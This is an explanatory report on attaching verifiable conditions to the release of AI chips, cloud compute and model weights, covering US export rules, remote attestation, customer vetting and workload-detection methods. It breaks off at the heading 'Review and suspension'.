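# Conditional release of AI chips, cloud access and model weights against verified attestations

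## What conditional release is and who takes part

Conditional release means handing over AI chips, computing capacity or model weights only after the customer has shown that it meets stated conditions. These mostly concern who the customer is, where the goods will be kept and what the customer will do with them. Merchants have long traded this way through banks and escrow agents, who hold back money or goods until the right papers arrive. Some conditional release already happens in AI, though much of the rest is still only proposed. The United States requires licences for many exports of advanced chips, and commercial software can withhold a decryption key from a machine that fails a security check.

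### Chips, training and weights

AI chips are processors for the heavy arithmetic in neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. They developed from graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA dominates the design of AI chips for data centres, and its H100 is a common example.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide a model's life into development and deployment. Training, the most expensive part of development, often takes thousands of linked chips, which process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. In deployment, the finished model does work for users, such as writing code or answering questions. Running the model this way is called inference. Running a single copy takes far less computing power than training, so anyone who has the weights in readable form and a modest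 number of chips effectively has the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights.

Many AI developers train on chips they rent from cloud companies, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls compute providers.

Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them by not shipping them. Sastry and colleagues argue that data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict because people can share them so easily, and this is their main reason for putting controls on chips. The argument is good for training but weaker for inference, because a stolen or published model can run on hardware too small for any regulator to notice.

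### Why release comes with conditions, and what that costs

Governments want to keep computing power from rival states and from people who would do harm with it. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists cyberattacks, biological weapons design and mass surveillance as the uses that worry US policymakers. Model developers also want to prevent theft. Sastry and colleagues point out that hackers or insiders could steal even an unpublished model, and that the thieves might be criminals or hostile states with little fear of legal penalties.

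The burden of chip export licensing falls largely on people who have done nothing wrong. According to CNAS, neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department have a reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export, so the licence rules apply to every shipment of chips above a certain performance, including many to harmless buyers. A smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. SIA (2025), the trade association of the US semiconductor industry, complained more strongly about the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the US government published in January 2025, objecting that it covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. SIA has a commercial interest because it represents the companies that sell the chips, and its forecast was never tested because the government rescinded the rule before enforcing it.

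Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls could also threaten personal privacy, expose commercially sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever runs them. They suggest exempting small-scale computing.

CNAS uses the same facts to argue for better checks. If a seller could confirm where a chip was, or that nobody was using it for large-scale training, the government could allow sales that a blanket rule blocks. So conditional release can loosen controls as well as tighten them. Whether it loosens them depends on how much the customer must reveal to pass the check and whether a dishonest customer can pass it anyway.

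### The parties, and one customer

The provider, which may be a chip seller, a cloud company or a model developer, supplies the goods to the customer. The attester is the person, body or device that signs a statement of fact, and the verifier examines that statement and decides whether it is credible. Some arrangements add a custodian, a third party that holds weights, keys or goods and releases them on agreed terms. One organisation often fills several of these roles. For example, a cloud company that checks its own tenants is both provider and verifier.

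A hypothetical data-centre operator outside the United States has two linked sites with 400 H100 chips each. It rents capacity to tenants, and it wants to buy more chips and run a developer's closed model on its own machines. The operator is a customer of the chip seller and the model developer, but a provider to its tenants, and the chip seller will want to know about those tenants.

Its size matters because of a US rule of November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for covered chips bound for a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, that gives more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. TPP, total processing performance, is the measure of chip power in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access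 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The operator could rent one whole site to a Chinese-owned tenant and stay well under the limit, but renting that tenant both sites would put it just over.

The parties in this arrangement have little reason to trust one another. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes what each one fears. The model's owner fears that the operator's administrators will copy the weights out of memory. The operator fears that the software it has agreed to run contains malicious code, and the tenant fears that the operator or the model's owner will read its data. NVIDIA sells hardware meant to solve this problem, but the description is accurate regardless of the product.

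### What the provider can still do afterwards

A cloud company keeps the chips, so it can stop a customer at once by cutting off access. Heim and colleagues count this among the tools that make compute providers useful to regulators. NVIDIA notes that a machine's operator can refuse or terminate a job even when encryption prevents it from reading the contents. But if the customer has already trained a model and copied the weights elsewhere, closing the account doesn't take the model back.

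The company also has to notice that something is wrong. Heim and colleagues think billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to total a customer's computing use. To learn what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, the company would currently have to inspect the customer's code and data.

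Delivered chips are much harder to get back. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After inspectors saw the chips there, the smuggler shipped them to China. CNAS found in 2024 that no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorised holder from using an exported AI chip, though some firms sell operating licences that let them switch off certain chip features remotely. Otherwise, a seller's main leverage is refusing the next order, which matters to the operator because it wants more chips but doesn't deter a shell company that never planned to order again.

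A provider keeps no control over plaintext (unencrypted) weights once it hands them over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the release of open weights as irreversible, since anyone can download the file, change it and run it on their own computers. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "irreversibly" across borders. Both reports discuss deliberate publication, but a private sale of plaintext weights to one customer is just as irreversible once that customer makes a copy for someone else.

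An operator can store encrypted model weights on its own disks but cannot run the model without a decryption key. A key broker is a service that sends this key only to a machine that has passed a check. The developer can later refuse to provide the next key, which gives it some of the control that a cloud company has, as long as the hardware keeps the decrypted weights out of the operator's reach.

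A cloud company can admit a tenant on modest evidence and keep watching, because it can act on what it sees later. A developer, however, has to finish every check before handing over plaintext weights.

### Declarations and attestations

Suppose the operator writes to the chip seller that none of its tenants has a Chinese parent company. That is a declaration, a customer's own statement that nobody has yet checked. If an auditor checks the tenants' ownership records and signs a report confirming this, the seller has an attestation, a statement by an identified body that can lose money or reputation if the statement is false. A remote attestation is a signed report, produced by a distant computer, that shows the computer's hardware and the software it is running.

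Official paperwork mixes the first two freely. A US rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, requires the exporter to certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must also certify that the final recipient "will employ rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures", meaning that the recipient will establish who its own customers are. The exporter's signature makes lying riskier, but both statements start out as declarations. An auditor with the shipping records could quickly turn the first into an attestation. The second can't be audited yet because it is a promise about how another company will behave in future.

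An attestation can also be true and still mislead. The inspectors in Malaysia could have signed an honest report that 2,400 chips were in that data centre, which was true that day but not necessarily afterwards.

Machines and people are suited to attesting to different facts. A server can report which firmware it started with, which an auditor couldn't see by looking at it. But it has no access to the share register or plans of the company that rents it, so people have to attest to those.

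### How remote attestation works

The usual reference is Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. One of the uses they describe is very close to the operator's case. A manufacturer wants to run its machine-learning model on devices that customers own, without letting those customers see the model, so its server releases the model or the decryption key only after the device passes the check. For one of the operator's servers, the check would run like this:

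1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number. A recording of some earlier, honest answer won't contain that number, so the operator can't replay one.
2. A protected part of the server measures the software. In practice this usually means computing a hash, a short string that comes out differently if anyone has changed the software at all.
3. The same protected part signs the measurement and the nonce with a private key that sits inside the chip. The chip's manufacturer has issued a certificate for the matching public key, which is how the verifier recognises genuine hardware.
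4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the values it expects, typically a list from the maker of the hardware or software.

The model developer then decides what to do with the result, and its own policy may still call for a refusal.

An intruder might tamper with the measuring code as well, so the process starts from code that is very hard to alter after manufacture. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, this first code measures the program that starts the operating system before letting it run, and that program then measures the core of the operating system. Nothing measures the first code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's statement about it, which means that every remote attestation depends on an ordinary institutional one.

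If the software must also stay hidden from the machine's owner, it runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the owner and can produce the signed report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) singles out the H100 because its trusted execution environment is on the AI chip, whereas older designs mainly protect the central processor. This helps the developer check what software the operator's server is running. The same paper rates the method as still needing research and development for a regulator who wants proof of what a customer is training. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon both sell trusted execution environments to cloud customers but don't offer them through the services on which they host AI models.

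Even a clean result gives limited assurance. The nonce shows that the server signed its answer after the verifier asked, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the measurements inside may date from when the machine started up, and that its state can change immediately after it answers. Anyone who extracts the signing key can forge any answer. CNAS cautions that such commercial mechanisms generally don't have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, which the operator has because it owns the building. The attestation report can also compromise privacy by revealing that a machine runs a weak version of its firmware, which would help an attacker.

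A verifier may also need to check whose machine it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A manufacturer's certificate doesn't show who owns a machine or where it is. One of the operator's H100s would carry the same valid certificate in a smuggler's warehouse as in the operator's rack. To tell the difference, a verifier needs a list of the particular chips it will accept, which for this customer means 800 entries, and some other evidence of where those chips are.

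## Writing release conditions that can be checked

Suppose the chip seller's contract requires the operator to keep its chips "at a secure and approved site". Both companies could sign that and later disagree about whether the operator had complied, because the clause leaves open what counts as secure, who approves the site and when anyone looks. To be checkable, a condition needs six parts:

1. the claim, which is the fact that has to hold;
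2. the evidence that would show it;
3. the attester, who signs for that evidence;
4. the verifier, who examines it and decides whether it is good enough;
5. the validity period, after which the customer needs fresh evidence;
6. the consequence if the evidence is missing, false or out of date.

The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China contains a condition with all six. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives exporters a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal if, among other things, an outside laboratory tests the chips. The claim is that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states, and the ceiling is 21,000 TPP per chip, which NVIDIA's H200 falls under. The evidence is the laboratory's measurements of a sample it picks itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters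 in the United States, test the chips there, have the necessary expertise and gain nothing from the export except its fee. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, is the verifier and must have the laboratory's certificate before any chips leave the country. Every shipment needs its own review, so an old certificate can't cover new chips. If an exporter neither supplies the certification nor commits to supplying it before export, the presumption of refusal applies again.

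The chips' performance is easy to check because a laboratory can measure it before they ship. The same rule is much looser about who will use the chips and for what.

How long evidence stays valid depends on how quickly the fact it supports can change. A chip's design performance stays the same for years, but its owner can move it overnight. Bank regulation offers a useful model for facts that change at a rate between these two, such as who owns a company. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) describes a proposal from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. A bank would verify a company's owners when the company opens its first account, again if the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and otherwise when its own risk procedures call for it. Similarly, a chip seller could accept an ownership certificate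 for a year but treat it as void as soon as it hears of a takeover.

### Signed claims about models

Software security already has a standard form for linking a claim to its attester. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends the claimant model, in which every statement about an AI model has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". An integrity claim identifies the exact files that A produced. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs A used to make them. A property claim can cover almost anything else, including a test score.

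For a large model, the signer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes. The recipient decides whether it trusts the signer, then checks the signature. It then recomputes the hashes from the files on its own disk and compares them with the signed list. It can also apply its own rules, such as refusing a risky file format. If the signer turns out to have lied, the recipient stops trusting that signer.

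According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Those signatures show that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but CoSAI says signing guarantees nothing about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Similarly, an evaluator's signature on a safety test doesn't show that the test was done carefully.

Signing would still help with safety tests. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call today's evaluations "largely trust-based". They say outsiders can't be confident that the evaluator tested the model in question, or that the developer didn't change it afterwards. If the evaluator's signed report includes the model's hash, anyone with the model files can detect a later change. The signature does little to prove which model was tested, because the recipient still has to take the evaluator's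 word that it tested those files.

The claimant model does little to penalize false claims. Losing the recipient's trust hurts a company that publishes models every month, but not an attester that only needs to be believed once. A developer that has already released plaintext weights because of a false claim recovers nothing by distrusting the signer, so the contract has to specify a penalty.

### The evidence available for each claim

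Providers can already get some evidence for most of the claims they care about, though its quality varies a lot.

| Claim | Best evidence available now | Attester | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Identity documents and ownership records | Customer, sometimes with an auditor | In use |
| Location | Dated record of chips seen on site | Inspector | In use |
| Amount of computing | Billing and usage records | Cloud company | In use for billing |
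| Software running | Remote attestation | The server's protected hardware | In use |
| Security of the site | ISO 27001 certificate or similar audit report | Audit firm | In use |
| Type of training run | Declaration compared with usage data | Developer and cloud company | Proposed |
| Safety-test result | Signed report that includes the model's hash | Evaluator | Tests in use; signed link to the model proposed |
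| Purpose of use | Declaration and list of users | Customer | In use, largely unchecked |

Ownership checks that satisfy banking rules can be too coarse for controls on chip access. US banks must identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company customer, plus one person who controls it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, data centres are expected to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and the other listed countries. A bank could therefore clear a tenant without recording that a Chinese shareholder owns 20% of it. In August 2026, FinCEN also stopped requiring US companies to report their owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). That removes one official record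 that investigators might have compared with a tenant's own account.

The audit firm Schellman certified a list of data-centre sites for the telecoms company Lumen under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate depends on annual surveillance audits, and its conditions include a warning that the audits don't aim to detect or prevent criminal activity. If it listed both of the operator's sites, a similar certificate would be decent evidence of orderly security routines but poor evidence that nobody on the staff was helping a smuggler.

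Chips might one day attest to more of this themselves. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss hardware that could report how much computing a training run used, how many chips worked together and where they were. They list physical tampering and the owner's privacy among the unsolved problems. Ammann and Dalrymple want to add a processor that could prove a model had passed a test without revealing the model. No release condition can rely on such a proof today, but they estimate that a three-year, $30 million programme could develop the idea far enough for industry to finish it.

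A more basic gap is that almost all this evidence concerns things the customer has chosen to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from showing that there is no undeclared computing. The paper considers states running thousands of chips for months, but the distinction matters for the operator too. Perfect records for 800 chips won't reveal a third site, and a claim that no tenant has a Chinese parent is reliable only if the tenant list is complete. The seller can ask an auditor to add up the computing billed to every listed tenant and compare it with what 800 chips could have supplied. Idle time and repairs would explain some of any difference, and the operator would have to account for the rest.

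### Conditions on facts and conditions on documents

Suppose the operator's two sites are in Norway, and the seller will send more chips only if the first 800 are still there. The contract could make delivery depend on a fact ("the chips are in Norway") or on a document ("a named inspector has certified that the chips are in Norway").

Under the factual version, the seller has to find out whether the condition was met and carries much of the risk of a mistake. If it delivers and the first 800 chips turn out to be in China, the operator never met the condition and the seller has a claim against it. But the seller must prove where the chips were on the day and collect from a company that may have vanished. If the seller refuses to deliver and the chips were in Norway all along, it has broken the contract.

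The documentary version of a condition is quick to check. A custodian who knows nothing about chips can compare the certificate with its description in the contract, looking for the right inspector, the right serial numbers and a recent date. Banks do much the same under letters of credit. But the seller would normally still have to deliver if the certificate were false but looked right, and it would bear the loss unless it could recover from the operator or the inspector. An honest operator could also miss its delivery because the inspector mistyped a serial number.

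A contract can combine the two versions. The seller delivers when it receives the certificate, and the customer separately promises that the certificate is true and agrees to pay a stated sum if it isn't. The seller can still decide quickly, and a false certificate costs the customer money, as long as the customer still exists and can pay.

US export law also mixes facts and paperwork. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), whether an exporter needs a licence depends on its "knowledge" of whom the data centre will serve. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and that the bureau expects the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough, the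 bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use until the exporter resolves the doubt. The exporter therefore bears the risk of missing paperwork, but if a tenant hides its Chinese parent well enough to leave no trace in the file, the exporter can argue that it didn't know.

Whichever version the parties choose, they also need to choose the right fact to check. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a chip that never leaves the overseas data centre where it was lawfully installed, while a customer in a restricted country rents it remotely. If that data centre were in Norway, an attestation that the chip is in Norway would remain true throughout and would not reveal the remote access.

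### Conditions before release and conditions that continue

A developer can't take plaintext weights back, so the only conditions that protect it are those about facts already true on the day of release, such as the buyer's identity or the completion of a site audit. If the buyer breaks a promise about future conduct, the developer can only sue for breach of contract.

The January rule relies on such a promise. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass weights trained on the chips to users the licence application didn't disclose, unless the bureau authorises the transfer. The bureau could punish a breach if it found one, but it couldn't recall the weights. A developer that encrypts the weights can turn part of the promise into a repeated check, because the customer's server must pass remote attestation each time it requests a decryption key.

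Developers will mostly have to write these terms themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights.

A cloud company can keep measuring use after access begins, so it can keep applying conditions such as the November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP. National Law Review puts an H100 at 15,832 TPP, so 757 H100s fit under the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that sites count together if a network joins them into a unified whole, even if they are far apart. The operator could meter the H100s that its Chinese-owned tenants use and block any request that would take the total past 757.

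Even this limit can be read in two ways. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as a limit on computing for a company from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. Two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 chips each might be within the limit if it applies to each company, but over it if it applies to all such companies combined, so a careful operator would add their chips together.

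The November rule also sets a condition that still applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that later crosses the limit needs its own licence, and National Law Review reports that an exporter shipping without a licence must warn the buyer of this. Data centres already over the limit got 90 days to obtain a licence if they wanted to continue. But the bureau has no meter on site, so it depends on the operator's records or on somebody reporting a breach.

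### Turning "civilian use only" into conditions

The January rule defines civilian use by the uses it rules out. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no military user will get remote access. To support this, it sends the buyer's description of its customer checks, a description of the site's physical security, and a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau commits to confirming relevant parts of this information by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The exporter has an interest in the sale, but it doesn't have to supply an independent report on any of this information.

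A seller and a model developer dealing with the hypothetical operator could ask for more. The time limits here are only illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Attester | Verifier | Valid for | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tenant is a military body, an intelligence agency or a weapons maker, or belongs to one | Identity and ownership records | Independent auditor | Chip seller | One year, or until ownership changes | Operator suspends the tenant or gets no more chips |
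| The tenant list is complete | Billing records compared with the capacity of 800 H100s | Independent auditor | Chip seller | Three months | Operator explains the gap within ten days or gets no more chips |
| All 800 chips are at the two declared sites | Serial numbers read during an unannounced visit | Inspector | Chip seller | Three months | Seller stops deliveries and tells the licensing authority |
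| The closed model runs only under approved software | Remote attestation | Server's protected hardware | Developer's key broker | Until the next key request | Broker withholds the key |

A tenant might also do the work for someone else. According to Katten, the November rule covers data-centre customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries. A civilian-use condition needs a similar term covering tenants that work for military clients. The auditor can confirm that every tenant's contract forbids undisclosed work for others, but generally can't confirm that every tenant obeys.

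A logistics company with clean ownership would pass every check even if it trained a route-planning model on the operator's chips and later sold it to an army. An inspector who read all of its code and data might still find no sign of the military use, since planning deliveries of food and of ammunition can be the same computation, and the company may not have thought of the army until the model was finished. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, in international agreements, even after inspectors have verified compliance with a technical rule, somebody still has to show separately that the rule serves the policy behind it.

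The seller therefore still has to rely on the tenant's declaration of what it intends and what later buyers will do with the results. The seller can ask each tenant to sign a specific declaration ("we will train route-planning models for our own delivery fleet") and make a false statement grounds for ending the tenancy. It can also ask the operator to protect staff who report misuse. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. These measures would not justify releasing something that would be dangerous in military hands.

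### Common drafting faults

The most common weakness is self-attestation by a party that profits from the answer, such as the exporter's confirmation of civilian use. Such an attestation shouldn't be the only evidence for anything important. Hiring an auditor doesn't fully solve the problem if the operator can choose a lenient one. The seller should name the acceptable firms in the contract, and the January rule's ban on laboratories with a stake in the deal is worth copying.

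Drafters also leave out expiry dates. The data-centre company Flexential (2022) published an audit report in which the auditor warns against applying its conclusions to the future, because conditions change and compliance can deteriorate. If a clause requires only "an audit report", the operator could present one from 2022. The clause should set a maximum age for the report at delivery and list the events that end its validity early, such as a change of owner or a move to another building.

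Some conditions have no competent attester. A site-security auditor could sign a statement that nobody is using the chips for weapons research, but has no way of knowing this and probably isn't trained to judge it. Before writing a clause, the drafter should identify a person or device that can observe the fact and is qualified to assess it. If there isn't one, the clause should ask for a declaration and label it as one.

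An otherwise good condition can fail if the contract doesn't specify what happens when it isn't met. If there is no set consequence for a late certificate, the seller has to either ignore the delay or start a dispute with a customer it wants to keep. Cancelling the contract is too harsh for a paperwork delay, so the seller may never do it. It is better to match the consequence to the breach, so that a late certificate pauses the next delivery, while a forged one ends the contract and is reported to the authorities. The contract also needs to specify who may order the pause and what the operator must produce to lift it.

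## Vetting cloud customers and metering their use

Suppose a company asks the operator for 100 H100s for 30 days and says it wants to run a customer-service chatbot. The operator has to decide whether to accept this tenant, and later whether the tenant is doing what it said. The risk is diversion, where the computing capacity goes to a user or use other than the declared one. Banks have much the same problem with money and deal with it through know-your-customer checks, which establish a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before and during the relationship.

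Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require similar checks from companies that rent out computing power. Their scheme would cover only customers whose total use passed a threshold, initially about the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models at the time. They cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models. The same checks would work for customers of any size.

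### Identity and ownership

The operator first asks for the tenant's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and checks them against government registers. Egan and Heim expect little difficulty, since a company will already have gathered most of this information for its bank. Heim and colleagues are more cautious, noting that customers can fake much of their account information and that some websites already claim to generate plausible identity documents with neural networks. For the largest customers, they suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer and its owners.

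Next, the operator traces the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim use much the same test as US banks, 25% ownership or substantial control. The test includes control because an owner's percentage can understate their control. If an investor owns 51% of one holding company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of the tenant, multiplying the shares gives the investor only about 13% of the tenant, but the investor can outvote everyone else at every level. An operator that only multiplies percentages will miss this owner, so it also needs to know who holds the votes and appoints the board at each level.

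Shell companies, which are legally registered but do no real business, are harder to deal with. The registered owner may be a real person with a clean record who takes orders from someone else. Egan and Heim hoped a new US register of company owners would help, but US companies no longer have to report to it. They also suggested that a government team investigate customers and make spot checks, which is realistic only because so few customers buy computing on that scale.

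The operator can look for warning signs itself. Egan and Heim list an unclear source of funding, connections from a country of concern, large data transfers to or from that country, and requests for much more computing than leading models typically need. A chatbot company with no staff and no product would be suspicious even if its ownership papers were in order. But a smuggler who took the time to build a small, genuine business first would probably pass these checks.

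### The declared use and the quota

The operator then records what the tenant plans to do and whether it will sublet any capacity. Egan and Heim ask for a high-level overview of the purpose, which may be too vague to test later, since an entry like "AI research" fits almost any use of the chips. A more specific entry, such as "one chatbot for retail customers in Norway, busiest during shop hours", gives the operator a pattern to compare with its meters.

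A quota sets a numerical limit based on the tenant's declaration. If the tenant expects its 100 chips to be busy half the time, that comes to 36,000 busy chip-hours over 30 days, and the operator makes this the limit. Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of their threshold, which here would mean 18,000 and 28,800 chip-hours. A tenant running a chatbot as declared would trigger the warnings around day 15 and day 24. If it ran all the chips continuously, the warnings would come after seven and a half days and 12 days, and the operator could ask why with more than half the month left.

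Heim and colleagues recommend measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer might start training a model with one provider and finish with another, so the total at each could stay below a limit even though the rate was high enough for a very large run.

It also matters whether a limit applies to total operations or to capacity. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so one of the operator's sites, with 400 chips at full speed, would do about 10²⁴ in 30 days. It would need eight years to reach the reporting level, so a scheme with that threshold is unlikely ever to cover any of this operator's tenants. The November 2026 rule reaches the operator because its limit applies to the capacity a customer can use at one time.

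### What the provider can see

Once a customer starts running workloads, the cloud provider has several kinds of data about that customer. Heim and colleagues used interviews with six commercial providers, along with other evidence, to establish what data cloud companies collect and how easily a customer could distort it.

| Data | Examples | What it can show | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
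| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Which servers work together, and probably on what type of job | By changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | Load on the chips' cores and memory | How much computing the customer actually did | By changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
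| Contents | Code, training data, settings | What the customer is building | Providers don't normally collect this |

The operator can estimate the size of a workload by multiplying the chips' top speed by their number and the rental time. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget, and for the chatbot tenant it is about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. If the server data show that the chips averaged a third of full speed, the empirical figure is about 9 × 10²². Either number is an upper limit for any single job, because the tenant may have run several.

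Identifying the type of workload takes more interpretation. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to have a fairly constant load, regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. A chatbot's load varies with user activity, and it has to send every answer out of the data center. If the tenant's chips ran at a steady load day and night for two weeks and sent almost nothing out, the operator would have good reason to doubt the declaration.

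Heim and colleagues suggest that providers prepare for this by recording known workloads on each kind of cluster they rent out. Providers can use the recordings to set simple thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that sorts new workloads into categories. The provider then compares the classifier's result with the customer's declaration, and staff follow up on doubtful cases. This is harder when a tenant rents "bare metal" servers, because the tenant controls all the software on them and the provider controls only the network and the building.

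### How reliable the inference is

The best evidence available to Heim and colleagues in 2024 came from academic tests in which classifiers reached about 95% accuracy. They doubted the figure would hold in a commercial data centre, because the academics had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few standard set-ups. They also thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

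*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that uses nine readings taken from NVIDIA chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, but no code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier to catch it. Accuracy averaged 92.2% on new kinds of disguise, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the disguise was built with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together, though the largest test used only eight chips.

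These results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud company can usually ensure this when metering its tenants, because it controls the machines. The chip seller can't assume it when checking the operator, because the operator could set its own software to report false readings.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings, even on models the classifier hadn't seen. They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%, and tested each one with a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. They then added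 a rule to improve this weak result, which raised it to at least 98%. Because the rule was made for that disguise, the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would catch disguises nobody has tried yet. The method also needs someone with physical access, and probably continuous monitoring on site.

A power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre's power use and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, from at least two meter readings a second. Only one of eight disguises defeated the method, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of those runs, with false alarms in 0.1% of runs. In small-scale training, the same disguise required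 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. Power data from a real building with many tenants on one supply will probably be messier than the simulated data.

All three methods show only whether the chips are training a model. That helps against the chatbot tenant, but it can't show what a tenant with permission to train is training, or for whom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that training and inference could become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge.

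### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when few customers are dishonest. For example, if 50 of 10,000 applicants intend diversion, a check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 45 of the 50 and about 498 other applicants.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intend diversion | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
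| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 flagged customers, about 8%, are dishonest. A provider that rejected everyone it flagged would turn away about eleven honest customers for each dishonest one, and would still accept five dishonest customers.

Checking flagged applicants a second time makes the flags much more reliable. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 40 of the 45 dishonest applicants and wrongly flags about 25 honest customers, so roughly 62% of the remaining flags are right. However, about ten dishonest applicants now get through instead of five. The second check has to use different evidence, because forged ownership papers that fooled one reviewer will probably fool another.

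The provider can also check only the applicants who want a large amount of computing. If there are 500 of them, including 40 of the 50 dishonest applicants, the original check would catch 36 dishonest applicants and wrongly flag 23 honest ones. That means 61% of flags would be right, but 14 dishonest applicants would get through, ten of them unchecked. This is a good argument for a threshold like Egan and Heim's if the danger comes mainly from large customers.

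The same arithmetic applies to workload classifiers. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, about 97% of the runs flagged as training were training, but training made up 62% of all runs. If hidden training were 1% of the work on a commercial cloud, only about a quarter of the flags would be right at the same error rates.

### Review and suspension

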